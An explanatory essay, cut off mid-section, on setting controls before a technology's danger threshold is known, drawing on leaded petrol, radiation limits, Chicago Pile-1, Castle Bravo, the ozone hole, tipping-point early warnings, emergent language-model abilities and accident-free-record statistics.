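# Setting controls on a technology before its danger threshold is known

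## Why control has to be chosen before the danger is located

Some technologies do little harm below a certain scale, dose or level of capability, and severe harm above it. Those who write the rules often have to do so before anyone knows where that threshold is, and the evidence that would locate it may arrive only after the technology has crossed it. The problem is old in the regulation of chemicals and radiation, and it also arises in fisheries, climate policy and, more recently, the governance of artificial intelligence.

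Leaded petrol is a well-documented case. General Motors began promoting tetraethyl lead as a fuel additive in the early 1920s, and it soon poisoned workers at a refinery in Bayway, New Jersey. The systematic review *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* reports that 80% of those affected had convulsions and five died. Sales stopped for a time, and the US Public Health Service had to decide whether they could resume. In October 1925 physicians examined service-station workers, most of whom seemed healthy. Many had "stippled" blood cells, a mark of lead exposure, but nobody yet understood the sign and no test for lead in the blood was available, according to LibreTexts' *Tetraethyllead*. The Service let the fuel back on the market in January 1926, after its committee found no good reason to continue the ban. The committee also strongly recommended further independent study, but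 this was not done.

Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned in April 1925 that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before the public or the government noticed the poisoning. *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century* (Mielke, 2018) reports that its use was nearly universal by 1950, and that before the 1940s no instrument could measure lead in quantities small enough to show what the additive was doing to people and their surroundings. The committee of 1926 therefore had no way to find the danger point, though it could have been more cautious.

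The *dangerous threshold* of a technology is the scale, dose or capability beyond which severe harm becomes possible or likely. The *level of control* is how strictly rules limit its development or use at a given time. *Crossing* means passing the dangerous threshold, whether or not anyone notices. For example, sales of leaded petrol passed any scale that could be called safe for city children sometime after 1926, but nobody at the time could have named the year.

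### Three kinds of ignorance

"We do not know the threshold" can mean that nobody knows whether a threshold exists, where it is, or whether we have already passed it. A sensible response to one of these uncertainties can be a poor response to another.

Early X-ray protection assumed that a safe dose existed. According to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, the Boston dentist William Rollins was the first to suggest a "tolerance" dose. By 1925 Arthur Mutscheller and Rolf Sievert had put numbers on the idea. According to a historical presentation from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Mutscheller proposed limiting exposure in any 30 days to one hundredth of the dose that reddens the skin, and Sievert proposed a yearly limit of one tenth of that dose. Mutscheller's limit comes to about 0.12 of the skin-reddening dose over a year, so the two nearly agree.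 Both men had worked downwards from an injury they could see. In the same period, the geneticist Hermann Muller, who irradiated fruit flies, argued that no safe threshold existed. *Linear No-Threshold Hypothesis* describes his view that any exposure could cause heritable mutations and that the risk rose in proportion to the dose.

The purpose of a limit depends on which view is right. If there is a threshold, a limit safely below it removes the harm, and anything stricter is wasted effort. If Muller was right, halving the dose only halves the harm, and the regulator has to decide how much harm a useful X-ray is worth. More research would not find a safe dose, because none would exist. Scientists have since come to the same view of lead and now consider no level safe.

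The managers of a fishery may be quite sure that the stock will collapse if it falls low enough, yet have no idea how low that is. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) analyzes this situation mathematically. A decision-maker draws down a reserve and knows only the probability distribution of the level at which it tips. While the reserve stays above the lowest level it has ever reached, the decision-maker runs no immediate risk of crossing the threshold, but also learns nothing more about where it is. Each new low brings both risk and information. The natural policy is to treat each new low as an experiment and to stay within the tested range unless the gain from going lower justifies the risk.

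People are bad at keeping to that policy. Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* discusses an argument by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters that political pressure pushes officials towards the optimistic end of an uncertain estimate, so fishing fleets overexploit a stock even under laws meant to prevent it.

Staying within the tested range is safe only if past steps have had time to show their effects. The Greenland ice sheet may already have passed the temperature at which its melting accelerates irreversibly, or it may be decades away from it. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, compare the position to that of a skater on thinning ice. The first crack triggers the catastrophe, which arrives when the ice breaks. While the ice holds, the skater can still turn back. The planner in their model can observe the break but not the crack. They define the "legacy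 of the past" as the probability that earlier steps have already triggered a catastrophe that has not yet arrived. This probability falls as time passes without incident and rises with each new step, so a rapid recent increase leaves a larger legacy than the same increase made long ago.

Earlier economic models assumed either that the catastrophe was bound to happen, so policy could only delay or soften it, or that every past step was proven safe, so policy had only to avoid new ones. Liski and Salanié allow for doubt between the two, and find that a larger legacy can push policy in either direction. If restraint would now do little to reduce the damage, a planner who suspects that the catastrophe is on its way should restrain less and take the benefits while they last. But if a retreat would limit the damage a good deal, the same suspicion calls for a sharp early cut, followed by a gradual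 relaxation if nothing happens. In their example of a pandemic that might overwhelm the hospitals, a planner who values life highly relative to economic activity imposes an early, strict lockdown, and later tolerates infections as high as those at which the lockdown began, or higher.

The fatalistic result depends entirely on the premise that holding back no longer helps. That premise can be wrong even after the threshold has been crossed. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026), a study of early warnings for tipping events, shows that a system can sometimes escape tipping if whatever is pushing it reverses quickly enough, although deciding and acting use up some of the time available.

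### Collingridge's dilemma of control

In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described why societies so often find themselves in this position. While a technology is young, people can still change its course, but they know too little about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. Later they know enough, but in his words, which Genus and Stirling (2018) quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow". (His own remedy was to favour decisions and technologies that people can cheaply correct.)

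The early half of the dilemma can arise even when something is known about the danger. Collingridge wrote that too little can be known to *warrant* control, and leaded petrol fits that wording well. In 1925 Henderson's warning was in the newspapers and the refinery workers were dead. But nobody had proof of harm at everyday exposures, and the authorities treated the lack of proof as a reason to permit the fuel. Proof was still lacking more than thirty years later, when the Ad Hoc Committee on Tetraethyl Lead (1959) advised the Surgeon General that he might wish to reconsider its recommendation if studies of the lead in people's bodies produced significant new data.

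How early a regulator can act depends a good deal on how much evidence the law requires. In February 1972 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed a health-based rule on lead in petrol, having read the Clean Air Act as not requiring irrefutable evidence of harm. This reading allowed the agency to act early, but Hanson, the official who wrote the proposal, had difficulty finding scientists who would support it in public, according to *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead*.

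By then leaded petrol was entrenched, which is the late half of the dilemma. Parson traces entrenchment to the way an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular buyers and sellers, while its harms tend to be delayed, diffuse and collective. When the harms become visible, companies and customers already have a stake in carrying on. In 1974 employees of the Ethyl Corporation published an article that attributed nearly all the lead in the soil around houses to paint. Mielke, whose surveys later implicated traffic, describes how the Minnesota legislature wanted to ban leaded petrol in the 1980s but had to petition Congress because federal law did not allow a state ban.

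The catalytic converter did much to end the deadlock over leaded petrol. New American cars needed converters from 1975 to reduce carbon monoxide and hydrocarbons, and lead ruins them. The EPA's rapid phasedown of lead in petrol followed on 1 January 1986, sixty years after the Public Health Service had allowed leaded petrol back on sale.

Timely control can be possible. Parson points out that industrial democracies have managed many risks of new technologies rather well, because even a novel machine usually does harm through familiar flows of material and energy. Regulators failed at first and caught up later. He also counts civil aviation and nuclear power as successes. The chains of events that lead to disaster in these fields are hard to analyse, but a fairly small number of competent organisations run the systems, and engineers can build in several layers of protection.

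Parson counts regulation that lags and then catches up as a success only if no sudden collapse or irreversible change happens in the meantime. A technology with a dangerous threshold may well fail that condition, in which case the right rule can arrive too late to prevent the harm.

### The evidence dilemma in AI

The current form of the problem comes from AI policy. After a summit at Bletchley Park in 2023, governments commissioned a scientific assessment of general-purpose AI, systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks. The second edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), describes an "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities change quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. If policymakers act early, they may adopt measures that are useless or even harmful, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

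This is Collingridge's dilemma, but Bengio and colleagues explain more fully why the evidence is missing. Part of the reason is scientific, since developers cannot always predict what a new model will do, and tests before release are an unreliable guide to its behaviour afterwards. Other evidence exists only inside companies, which know what data they trained on, what safety problems arose and how their models performed in internal evaluations. A government can obtain the companies' evidence by requiring disclosure, but it cannot obtain results from tests that have not yet been invented.

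Bengio and colleagues also describe obstacles that would remain even if the evidence were complete. A firm that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful competitor. Many harms fall on third parties, which weakens a firm's incentive to prevent them. Major legislation usually takes years, while the best systems improve noticeably from month to month.

Collingridge described technologies as poorly understood at first and entrenched later. With AI, policymakers face a technology that is already hard to withdraw while it is still poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, while basic questions about the risks remain open.

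AI companies have also had to decide how strictly to control their models without knowing whether the models had crossed a danger threshold. In 2025, several companies released new models with additional safeguards after testing left them unable to rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing biological weapons. Many developers now try to prepare for such decisions by defining capability thresholds, which are abilities that call for stronger protection.

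### Control too loose, control too strict

Anyone who sets a level of control without knowing the danger threshold may let the technology cross it or may forbid something safe. These two errors harm different people.

When control is too loose, many of the people harmed had no part in the decision. Leaded petrol damaged children's intelligence and attention, and contributed to heart disease, stroke and early death in adults. *Relation of blood lead levels and lead in gasoline* puts the premature deaths worldwide in the millions and the peak of use as late as the 1970s and 1980s. The harm continued after the rule changed because lead had settled into city soil, where wind and dry weather stir it up again. Mielke found children in parts of New Orleans with excessive exposure long after the phasedown. Cleaner soil can reduce that exposure, but it cannot undo the harm to earlier children. Some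 AI releases are more literally permanent, because a developer cannot recall a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) after publishing them, as Bengio and colleagues note.

When control is too strict, the losses fall on would-be producers and on everyone who would have benefited. These people are harder to count, since many of them never learn what they missed. A comparison by Parson suggests how large such losses could be. He cites an estimate that pollution from American coal-fired power stations caused 13,200 deaths from respiratory illness in 2010. That is more than three times the toll he gives for the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which was roughly 35 deaths soon afterwards and about 4,000 projected from cancer.

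If strict rules or public fear kept coal plants running where reactors could have replaced them, that caution caused deaths. Comparing deaths from coal and nuclear power does not establish that this happened, because reactors also had to compete on cost. The comparison also leaves out the land and homes that people lost around Chernobyl. Nuclear power's low death toll is weak evidence that the control was excessive, because strict control is part of the reason the toll is low.

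An overly strict rule is, in principle, easier to reverse than an overly loose one, because a later generation can still adopt the technology. It cannot reverse the poisoning of a population or the collapse of a fishery in the same way. This is the main reason to give more weight to the danger of being too loose when the possible harm is severe and permanent.

Strict rules can still long outlast their usefulness. Bengio and colleagues warn that acting too early can entrench ineffective interventions, and officials and firms that have built their routines around a rule may resist changing it. A restriction can also prevent people from finding out that it is too strict. A fishery manager who never lets the stock reach a new low never learns how much lower it could safely have gone, and a regulator who keeps a technology well inside its tested range never learns how much further it could safely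 have gone. When control is too loose, the mistake tends to become apparent eventually through the harm it permits, though with lead that took half a century.

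## Why some thresholds give warning and others are noticed only afterwards

Some dangerous thresholds can be located before anyone reaches them, as the first nuclear reactor shows. In November 1942, a team under the physicist Enrico Fermi began stacking graphite bricks and lumps of uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. They knew that at some size the stack, Chicago Pile-1, would sustain a chain reaction, in which neutrons released by one splitting uranium nucleus split others. They wanted to produce this reaction, but not by accident while the crew stood around the pile. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) describes how the team worked out in advance where the threshold was.

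### Chicago Pile-1

The behaviour of the pile depends on how many neutrons each neutron gives rise to, on average, in the next generation. Physicists call this number k. If k is below 1, a chain that starts with one neutron dies out after producing 1 + k + k² + k³ + … neutrons in all. The sum is the multiplication, M:

M = 1/(1 − k)

M is 2 when k is 0.5, 10 when k is 0.9, and 100 when k is 0.99. At k = 1 the pile is "critical", which means the chain sustains itself, and the sum has no limit.

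M is awkward to forecast from because it stays small for a long time and then rises sharply. Its reciprocal is much easier to use because 1/M equals 1 − k, so it shrinks as k rises and reaches zero exactly at criticality. Experimenters do not need to know k to use this method. *Criticality Experiments with Fast 25 and 49 Metal and Hydride Systems* (Hutchinson, Alwin and colleagues, 2021) explains that a detector's count rate is proportional to M as long as the neutron source and the detector's position and efficiency stay the same. Experimenters can therefore add some material, count neutrons, plot 1/M and extend the curve down to zero.

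Fermi used a variant of this method. Every night the team left a piece of indium foil near the centre of the pile, where neutrons made it radioactive, and the next morning they measured its activity, A. If the materials were only just good enough to sustain a chain reaction in an infinitely large pile, A would grow in proportion to the square of the pile's radius, R, so R²/A would stay constant. With better materials, R²/A falls as the pile grows and reaches zero at the critical size. Some of Fermi's measurements follow, with R in centimetres and A in counts per minute.

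| Layers completed | A | R²/A |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 42 | 390 |
| 36 | 470 | 149 |
| 45 | 1,360 | 70 |
| 51 | 4,400 | 25 |
| 54 | 12,400 | 9.5 |

A straight line through the values for layers 15 and 36 reaches zero at about layer 49. A line through layers 36 and 45 reaches zero at about layer 53, and one through layers 51 and 54 at about layer 56, which was correct. The curve flattened as it fell, so the early forecasts put the threshold several layers too early, which was safer than putting it too late.

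According to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the pile reached its critical size at three quarters of the height that the most cautious estimates required. Earlier experiments on smaller piles had led the team to underestimate k. If they had relied on calculation alone and not taken measurements as they built, they would have reached the threshold well before they expected to.

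Fermi's team also kept the pile under control while measuring it. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020) describes how rods covered in cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, stayed locked in place during construction except when the team removed them once a day to measure neutron activity. Any one rod could keep the reaction from sustaining itself. On 2 December, with 57 layers in place, Fermi had the last rod withdrawn. The neutron multiplication factor, k, was then about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled roughly once a minute. After 28 minutes, the team used a safety rod to end the run at about half a watt.

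Fermi's forecast depended on three conditions. The team knew from a well-understood theory what would happen to the curve at the threshold. They had a precursor, a quantity that changes measurably before the threshold is reached. And they could build in small steps and stop after each one.

Accidents at Los Alamos soon showed how much the small steps mattered. In August 1945 Harold Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks, which reflect neutrons, around a 6.2-kilogram plutonium sphere. One brick slipped from his hand onto the assembly, which went critical at once. He pushed it off quickly, but died 28 days later. Louis Slotin died the following year after a demonstration with the same plutonium core, in which only a screwdriver held up one side of a beryllium reflector. The physics was the same as in Chicago, and a neutron counter would have shown the assembly approaching criticality,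 but a slipping brick or reflector can take it the rest of the way faster than a person can respond. Hutchinson and colleagues report that after Slotin's death the laboratory began to run such experiments remotely. It required a forecast of the critical point from measurements below it, and limited the speed of assembly so that people had time to react.

### Castle Bravo

The designers of a hydrogen bomb can't approach its explosion in small steps and stop just short of it, so they have to calculate the yield and then set the bomb off. In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen device at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. *Castle Bravo revisited* (Wellerstein, 2013) gives the maximum predicted yield as 6 megatons of TNT, and Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons. The actual yield was 15 megatons.

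The danger threshold here was the size of explosion beyond which people outside the danger zone would be harmed. The explosion affected ships outside the computed zone. Fallout fell on inhabited islands more than a hundred miles downwind and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and Wellerstein reports that the Marshall Islanders suffered long-term harm.

For decades the standard explanation was that the bomb's designers had left a reaction out of their model. The fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they had supposedly counted on lithium-6 to produce energy and ignored lithium-7. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of how courts should handle the claim that a particle collider might destroy the Earth, retells this story as an example of an incomplete model misleading experts.

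Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, say that this explanation is false. They agree that physicists knew little about lithium-7 at the time. The estimate of how readily it produces tritium, a fusion fuel, rose more than sixfold between March and July 1954. But when Los Alamos scientists recalculated the explosion with modern computer codes, they found that lithium-7 had contributed little to the yield. Colleagues at the Livermore laboratory got similar results with their own codes. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations, perhaps in the equations for how materials behave under extreme pressure, and doubt that anyone will ever fully explain the error.

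The corrected history is more worrying than the familiar one because specialists with seventy years of hindsight still cannot say which part of the model was wrong. It is therefore hard to see what check in 1954 would have caught the error, whereas checking a model for missing reactions would guard against an omitted reaction. Another prediction failed later in the same series, when the Castle Romeo test yielded 11 megatons, three times its predicted value.

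The fallout was a separate failure. An earlier hydrogen bomb test, Mike, which the United States carried out on a coral reef in 1952, had produced a lot of similar contamination. But the wind carried it over open sea, and the monitoring seems to have taken place only on islands, so many planners came to believe that Mike had produced very little fallout. Wellerstein judges that the Bravo disaster was avoidable despite the uncertainty about yield and weather. Coral is about the worst surface on which to set off a bomb, and a bomb whose fireball does not touch the ground produces far less fallout, even at a very high yield. The planners could therefore have made the test much safer without knowing how big the explosion would be.

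### The ozone hole

Scientists correctly identified the danger of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and were still surprised by it. Molina and Rowland (1974), in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes*, pointed out that nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down. The molecules drift up over the years until ultraviolet light splits them and frees their chlorine, which destroys ozone. One chlorine atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules because it is regenerated at the end of each cycle of reactions.

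Models built on this chemistry forecast that the ozone layer would thin slowly around the globe, by several per cent over many decades and mostly at high altitude. *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction* (Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin, 1985) reported a much larger loss that no model had predicted. The British Antarctic Survey's instrument at Halley Bay had recorded about 300 Dobson units of ozone (a measure of the total amount overhead) in a typical October of the 1960s, but fewer than 200 by October 1984. More than a third of the ozone over the station was disappearing every spring.

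The models had included only reactions between gases. In the polar winter, thin clouds form in the stratosphere, and reactions on the surfaces of their particles convert inactive chlorine compounds into forms that destroy ozone once the sun returns. Unlike at Bravo, researchers did find the missing process, and did so within a few years.

Existing measurements could have revealed the ozone loss sooner. A NASA satellite had been passing over Antarctica since 1978, but the processing software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units as probable errors. NASA's scientists kept those readings, despite a popular story that the computers threw them away, and were still checking whether they were real when the British paper appeared. A reading that far outside expectations looks like an instrument fault, so people tend to check the instrument first.

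Harm from CFCs also lags well behind emissions. The molecules take years to reach the stratosphere, and the main types last for roughly 50 to 100 years. By 1985, decades of further ozone loss were already on the way, the kind of legacy Liski and Salanié describe. The hole kept growing for more than a decade after governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut production. Small steps would have done little to help a regulator here, because the effect of each step would have become visible only after many more had followed.

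### Critical slowing down

*Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer et al., 2009) describes a way to detect some approaching thresholds without a detailed model. The method relies on critical slowing down, the tendency of many systems to recover more and more slowly from small disturbances as they near a tipping point.

A common picture of this is a ball in a valley. The ball represents the state of the system, such as the amount of algae in a lake, and the valley represents the conditions that keep it there. In a steep valley, the ball rolls back quickly after a push. As conditions worsen, the valley flattens and the ball takes longer to return, and at the tipping point the valley disappears. Fermi's pile behaved similarly. When a control rod was only a centimetre from its critical position, the pile's relaxation time, a measure of how slowly its neutron level changes,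 was about four hours.

A small displacement from equilibrium shrinks in proportion to e^(λt), where λ is the recovery rate. λ is negative while the system is stable, and the system tips when λ rises to zero. For a system of many variables, *Deep learning for predicting the occurrence of tipping points* (Zhuge, Li and Chen, 2024) defines λ as the largest real part of the eigenvalues of the Jacobian, the matrix of how strongly each variable affects the rate of change of the others.

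Researchers can rarely disturb a lake deliberately and time its recovery, so they watch how it responds to small, natural random disturbances. In measurements taken at a regular interval Δt, each deviation from equilibrium is roughly α times the one before, plus fresh noise, where α = e^(λΔt). As λ approaches zero, α approaches 1, and successive measurements resemble each other more closely, a resemblance called lag-1 autocorrelation. The fluctuations also grow, because their variance equals that of the noise divided by 1 − α². A rise in α from 0.5 to 0.9 makes the variance about four times as large. To look for these changes, an analyst removes the long-term trend from a record, calculates the autocorrelation and variance in a window that slides along it, and checks whether both rise.

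A joint rise suggests that a threshold may be near, but it does not show how far away it is. The most familiar kind of tipping point is a fold, where a stable and an unstable equilibrium meet and vanish. In the simplest model of a fold, the recovery rate shrinks with the square root of the remaining distance, so it falls gently at first and steeply at the end. An analyst who extends the current trend in a straight line to zero will therefore place the threshold twice as far away as it really is. The straight lines in Chicago erred in the safe direction, because they placed the threshold too early.

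Warning indicators can also give false alarms. In *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*, Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems whose conditions never changed, so none was approaching a tipping point. A few collapsed anyway, by chance. Among those few, the usual indicators often rose before the collapse, because a system that drifts to the edge by chance also moves a long way in one direction. Researchers who test an indicator on famous historical collapses make the same selection, so they are likely to overrate it. In a second paper that year, *Quantifying limits to detection of early warning for critical transitions*, Boettiger and Hastings treated detection as a trade-off in which raising the alarm at a weaker signal means fewer misses but more false alarms. The available records are often short and noisy, and in that case there may be no alarm level that keeps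 both errors acceptably low.

Some systems also tip without slowing down first. In *Potential Pitfalls in Visual Models of Tipping Points*, Dechert, Gurevich and Heusler (2025) distinguish tipping caused by the valley disappearing from tipping caused by a large random shock that throws the ball out of an unchanged valley. In their equations, the valley's effective depth is proportional to its real depth divided by the square of the noise amplitude, so doubling the size of the shocks cuts the effective depth to a quarter. An indicator that tracks the valley's shape will miss this effect, and strong enough shocks can tip the system while it is still far from any tipping point.

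Newer methods try to predict where the threshold is as well as whether it is near. Zhuge and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated systems with three types of tipping point, then tested it on systems it had not seen. On data from ecological and climate models, its predictions were off by about 9% on average, compared with about 23% for a simpler network. They also tested it on measurements from a real experiment in which rising light made a population of cyanobacteria collapse at 1,091 units. Three of the seven records they gave the network stopped at 879 units, and the other four began closer to the collapse. The average error was just under 4%.

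These results are good, but they come from favourable cases. The network needs a record of whatever is pushing the system towards its threshold, so somebody must already know what that is. The score measures how far a predicted tipping point is from the real one, so it doesn't measure how often the network would raise a false alarm about a system that never tips.

One of the experiments that Zhuge and colleagues used also shows that the faster conditions change, the further they can go before a crossing becomes visible. A heated device began to oscillate loudly once the voltage was high enough. When the experimenters raised the voltage by 20 millivolts per second, the oscillations appeared at 1.72 volts. At 60 millivolts per second, they appeared at 1.87 volts.

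### Do AI abilities appear abruptly?

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, have no agreed equivalent of 1/M. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error in predicting text will fall as they use more computation to train it, but the model's abilities are much harder to predict.

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems across a wide range of sizes, and the score then jumped at 13 billion parameters. If a dangerous ability appeared in the same way, tests on smaller models would give no warning.

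Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. Suppose an answer has five symbols and earns a point only if all five are right. If the model's chance of getting each symbol right rises from 50% to 90% to 99%, its chance of earning the point rises from 3% to 59% to 95%. The score seems to jump even though the underlying skill improves steadily. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit on arithmetic problems, the jumps largely disappeared. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in a large collection of tests appeared under just two scoring rules, both all-or-nothing.

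This is a strong argument about measurement, but it is less reassuring about danger, because many harmful tasks are themselves all-or-nothing. Suppose that a cyberattack has 20 steps and fails if any one of them fails. An AI system that gets each step right 90% of the time will succeed in about 12% of attempts, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed in about 82%, which is a real jump for the victims. Schaeffer and colleagues do offer hope of a warning, because a developer who tracks the success rate on single steps might see the jump coming.

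Later work suggests that such precursors exist for some abilities and are hard to find for others. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng, Dong and Tang, 2024) found that performance on some tests stayed at the level of guessing until a model's text-prediction error fell below a certain value, even under smoother scoring rules. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell and colleagues (2024) gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear in smaller models than it otherwise would. In some cases this let them predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. This is perhaps the field's closest equivalent to Fermi's method, but its range is short, since developers may increase compute more than fourfold from one generation of models to the next.

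*Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao et al., 2025) trained many small models that were identical except for their random starting values. On some tasks a model either learned the skill or did not, with little in between, and larger models were more likely to learn it. A developer who trains one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump even though the odds of learning the skill had changed gradually. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed published data and found that performance on specific tasks followed a simple, predictable trend only 39% of the time. Small changes to the experimental set-up could alter the trend completely.

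So the dispute is partly about words. Many abrupt jumps in ability do have an underlying quantity that changes gradually. But a developer can use that quantity as a warning only if they know to measure it before the ability appears, and at present researchers often identify it only afterwards.

### Recognizing a warning together

A group can also fail to act on a warning that every member can see, as Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on the risks of advanced AI, argued in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work.

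Yudkowsky starts from an experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, who let smoke seep into a room where students were filling in forms. Of the students who sat alone, 75% reported the smoke. When three students sat together, somebody reported it in only 38% of the groups. When a student sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10% of the students reported it. Each person saw that the others were calm and concluded that there was no emergency. Yudkowsky thinks a fire alarm is useful mainly because it makes leaving socially acceptable. The alarm is often only weak evidence of a fire, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it. He argues that no event will do this for AGI, because experts have not agreed on any sign that would mean it was close.

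Even the people who build a technology can be wrong about how near it is. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years, but they flew in 1903. In 1939 Fermi was about 90% sure that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and he produced one in 1942.

Fermi's case supports only part of this argument. His guess in 1939 was poor, but he soon began testing it with measurements. Reed reports that Fermi's group at Columbia University estimated that same spring that each fission released about two neutrons, which left a chain reaction possible. In 1942 the group built a series of test piles and calculated what k would be in an infinitely large version of each. The first gave 0.87 and the second about 0.92. By July they had a value above 1, which meant that a large enough pile of those materials would go critical. People inside the project therefore had about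 five months' notice, while the public had none because the work was secret.

Other experts misread the evidence. In January 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe concluded from a faulty experiment that graphite absorbed too many neutrons to be useful in a reactor. The German programme turned to heavy water, which was hard to obtain, and had still not achieved a chain reaction when the war ended. A German physicist judging by his own programme's progress would have thought the threshold much further away than it was.

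The Wright brothers also had better evidence soon after Wilbur's gloomy remark, which he made after a disappointing season of gliding. That winter they tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, and in 1902 they flew a much better glider. Both of Yudkowsky's examples show that even leading experts' intuition is unreliable a few years ahead, but not that the experts lacked signs shortly before the event. He also chose technologies that did arrive, which is the kind of selection that Boettiger and Hastings warn about. A fair test would include experts who expected a breakthrough that never came.

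In her reply, *Beyond fire alarms* (2021), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts doubts that people need a single, unmistakable alarm before they can act together. Evidence and public argument can gradually change what it seems reasonable to worry about, and some people will act early even if others think them foolish. On this view, it is a mistake to despair at the lack of a fire alarm or to spend effort waiting for one.

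The history of CFCs partly supports her view. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, based on a theory and laboratory work, seven years before anyone reported the ozone hole. International negotiations had also begun before the discovery. But countries did not agree to a treaty with binding cuts until 1987, when the hole was front-page news, and it is hard to know how strong the treaty would have been without the discovery.

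Leaded petrol fits Grace's argument less well. Henderson warned publicly about it in 1925, and evidence built up for decades without changing the rules. One difference is that the companies selling the additive also paid for much of the research on it, so the public argument Grace relies on was one-sided for a long time.

Bravo did act somewhat like a fire alarm. The United States had to admit publicly that it had a hydrogen bomb, and people far from any test site learned what fallout was. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the public outcry contributed to the treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space in 1963, nine years after the fallout reached the islands.

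## What a record without accidents can and cannot show

When a technology gives no clear warning of its danger threshold, people tend to conclude from years without a disaster that it is probably safe to continue. That conclusion can be sound only if the next use resembles the past ones and any harm from past uses would have become apparent by now.

### The rule of three

Suppose a machine has the same unknown chance, p, of a serious accident each time it runs, and that one run has no effect on the next. The chance of n runs without an accident is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean record becomes. A common convention is to set the upper bound at the value of p for which a record this clean would occur only 5% of the time:

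(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a technology has run n times without an accident, the 95% upper bound on its accident rate is about 3/n. The bound is about 3% after a hundred accident-free runs and about 0.3% after a thousand. Showing from experience alone that accidents happen less than once in a million runs takes about three million accident-free runs.

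A short record without accidents is therefore weak evidence of safety. The space shuttle flew 24 times without a fatal accident before the loss of Challenger in January 1986, which puts the upper bound on the risk of such an accident at about 12% per flight. The National Academies' *An Improved Critical Item Risk Assessment Procedure* gives the long-run rate of catastrophic failure for solid rocket motors of a mature design as one in 50. The shuttle used two, so its risk from the motors alone was about one in 25 per flight. A vehicle with that risk has a 38% chance of completing 24 flights safely.

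The rule also requires every run to carry the same risk. If 50 lorries safely cross a bridge of unknown strength, with loads of 1 tonne, 2 tonnes and so on up to 50, the rule of three would put the risk of the next crossing below 6%. But if the next load is 51 tonnes, that bound doesn't apply, because the risk can change with the load and so there is no single p to bound. Sending the 50-tonne load across a thousand more times would not show whether the bridge can hold 51.

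### A fixed threshold that nobody has located

For a technology that keeps growing, the bridge is often the better comparison. Call the unknown dangerous threshold T, and let F(x) be the probability, judged before anyone began, that T is at or below level x. Reaching x safely rules out every value of T up to x. The remaining possibilities had a total probability of 1 − F(x), so the chance that a further step of size d crosses the threshold is:

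[F(x + d) − F(x)] / [1 − F(x)]

The numerator is the original probability that the threshold lies within the next step, and the denominator rescales it because the lower values have been ruled out. If the step is very small, dividing the result by d gives the *hazard rate*, the chance of crossing the threshold per unit of step size, given that no earlier step has crossed it.

The answer depends heavily on F, which statisticians call the prior. Here is the risk of a step of 5 under three different priors:

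| Prior belief about the threshold | Step from 10 | Step from 50 | Step from 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 | 5.6% | 10% | 50% |
| Exponential, with a mean of 100 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Power law: the chance that T exceeds x is 1/x, for x above 1 | 33% | 9% | 5% |

Under the uniform prior, the first step from zero carries a 5% risk, which rises to 10% by level 50. The risk rises because the threshold must be below 100, so each safe step leaves a smaller range where it could be. This prior suits someone who is sure a limit exists and knows roughly how far away it could be, such as a fishery manager who knows that the stock must collapse before it reaches zero.

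The exponential prior has no such ceiling. However far the technology has advanced, the remaining distance to the danger threshold has the same distribution as at the start, so a safe record does not change the risk of the next step.

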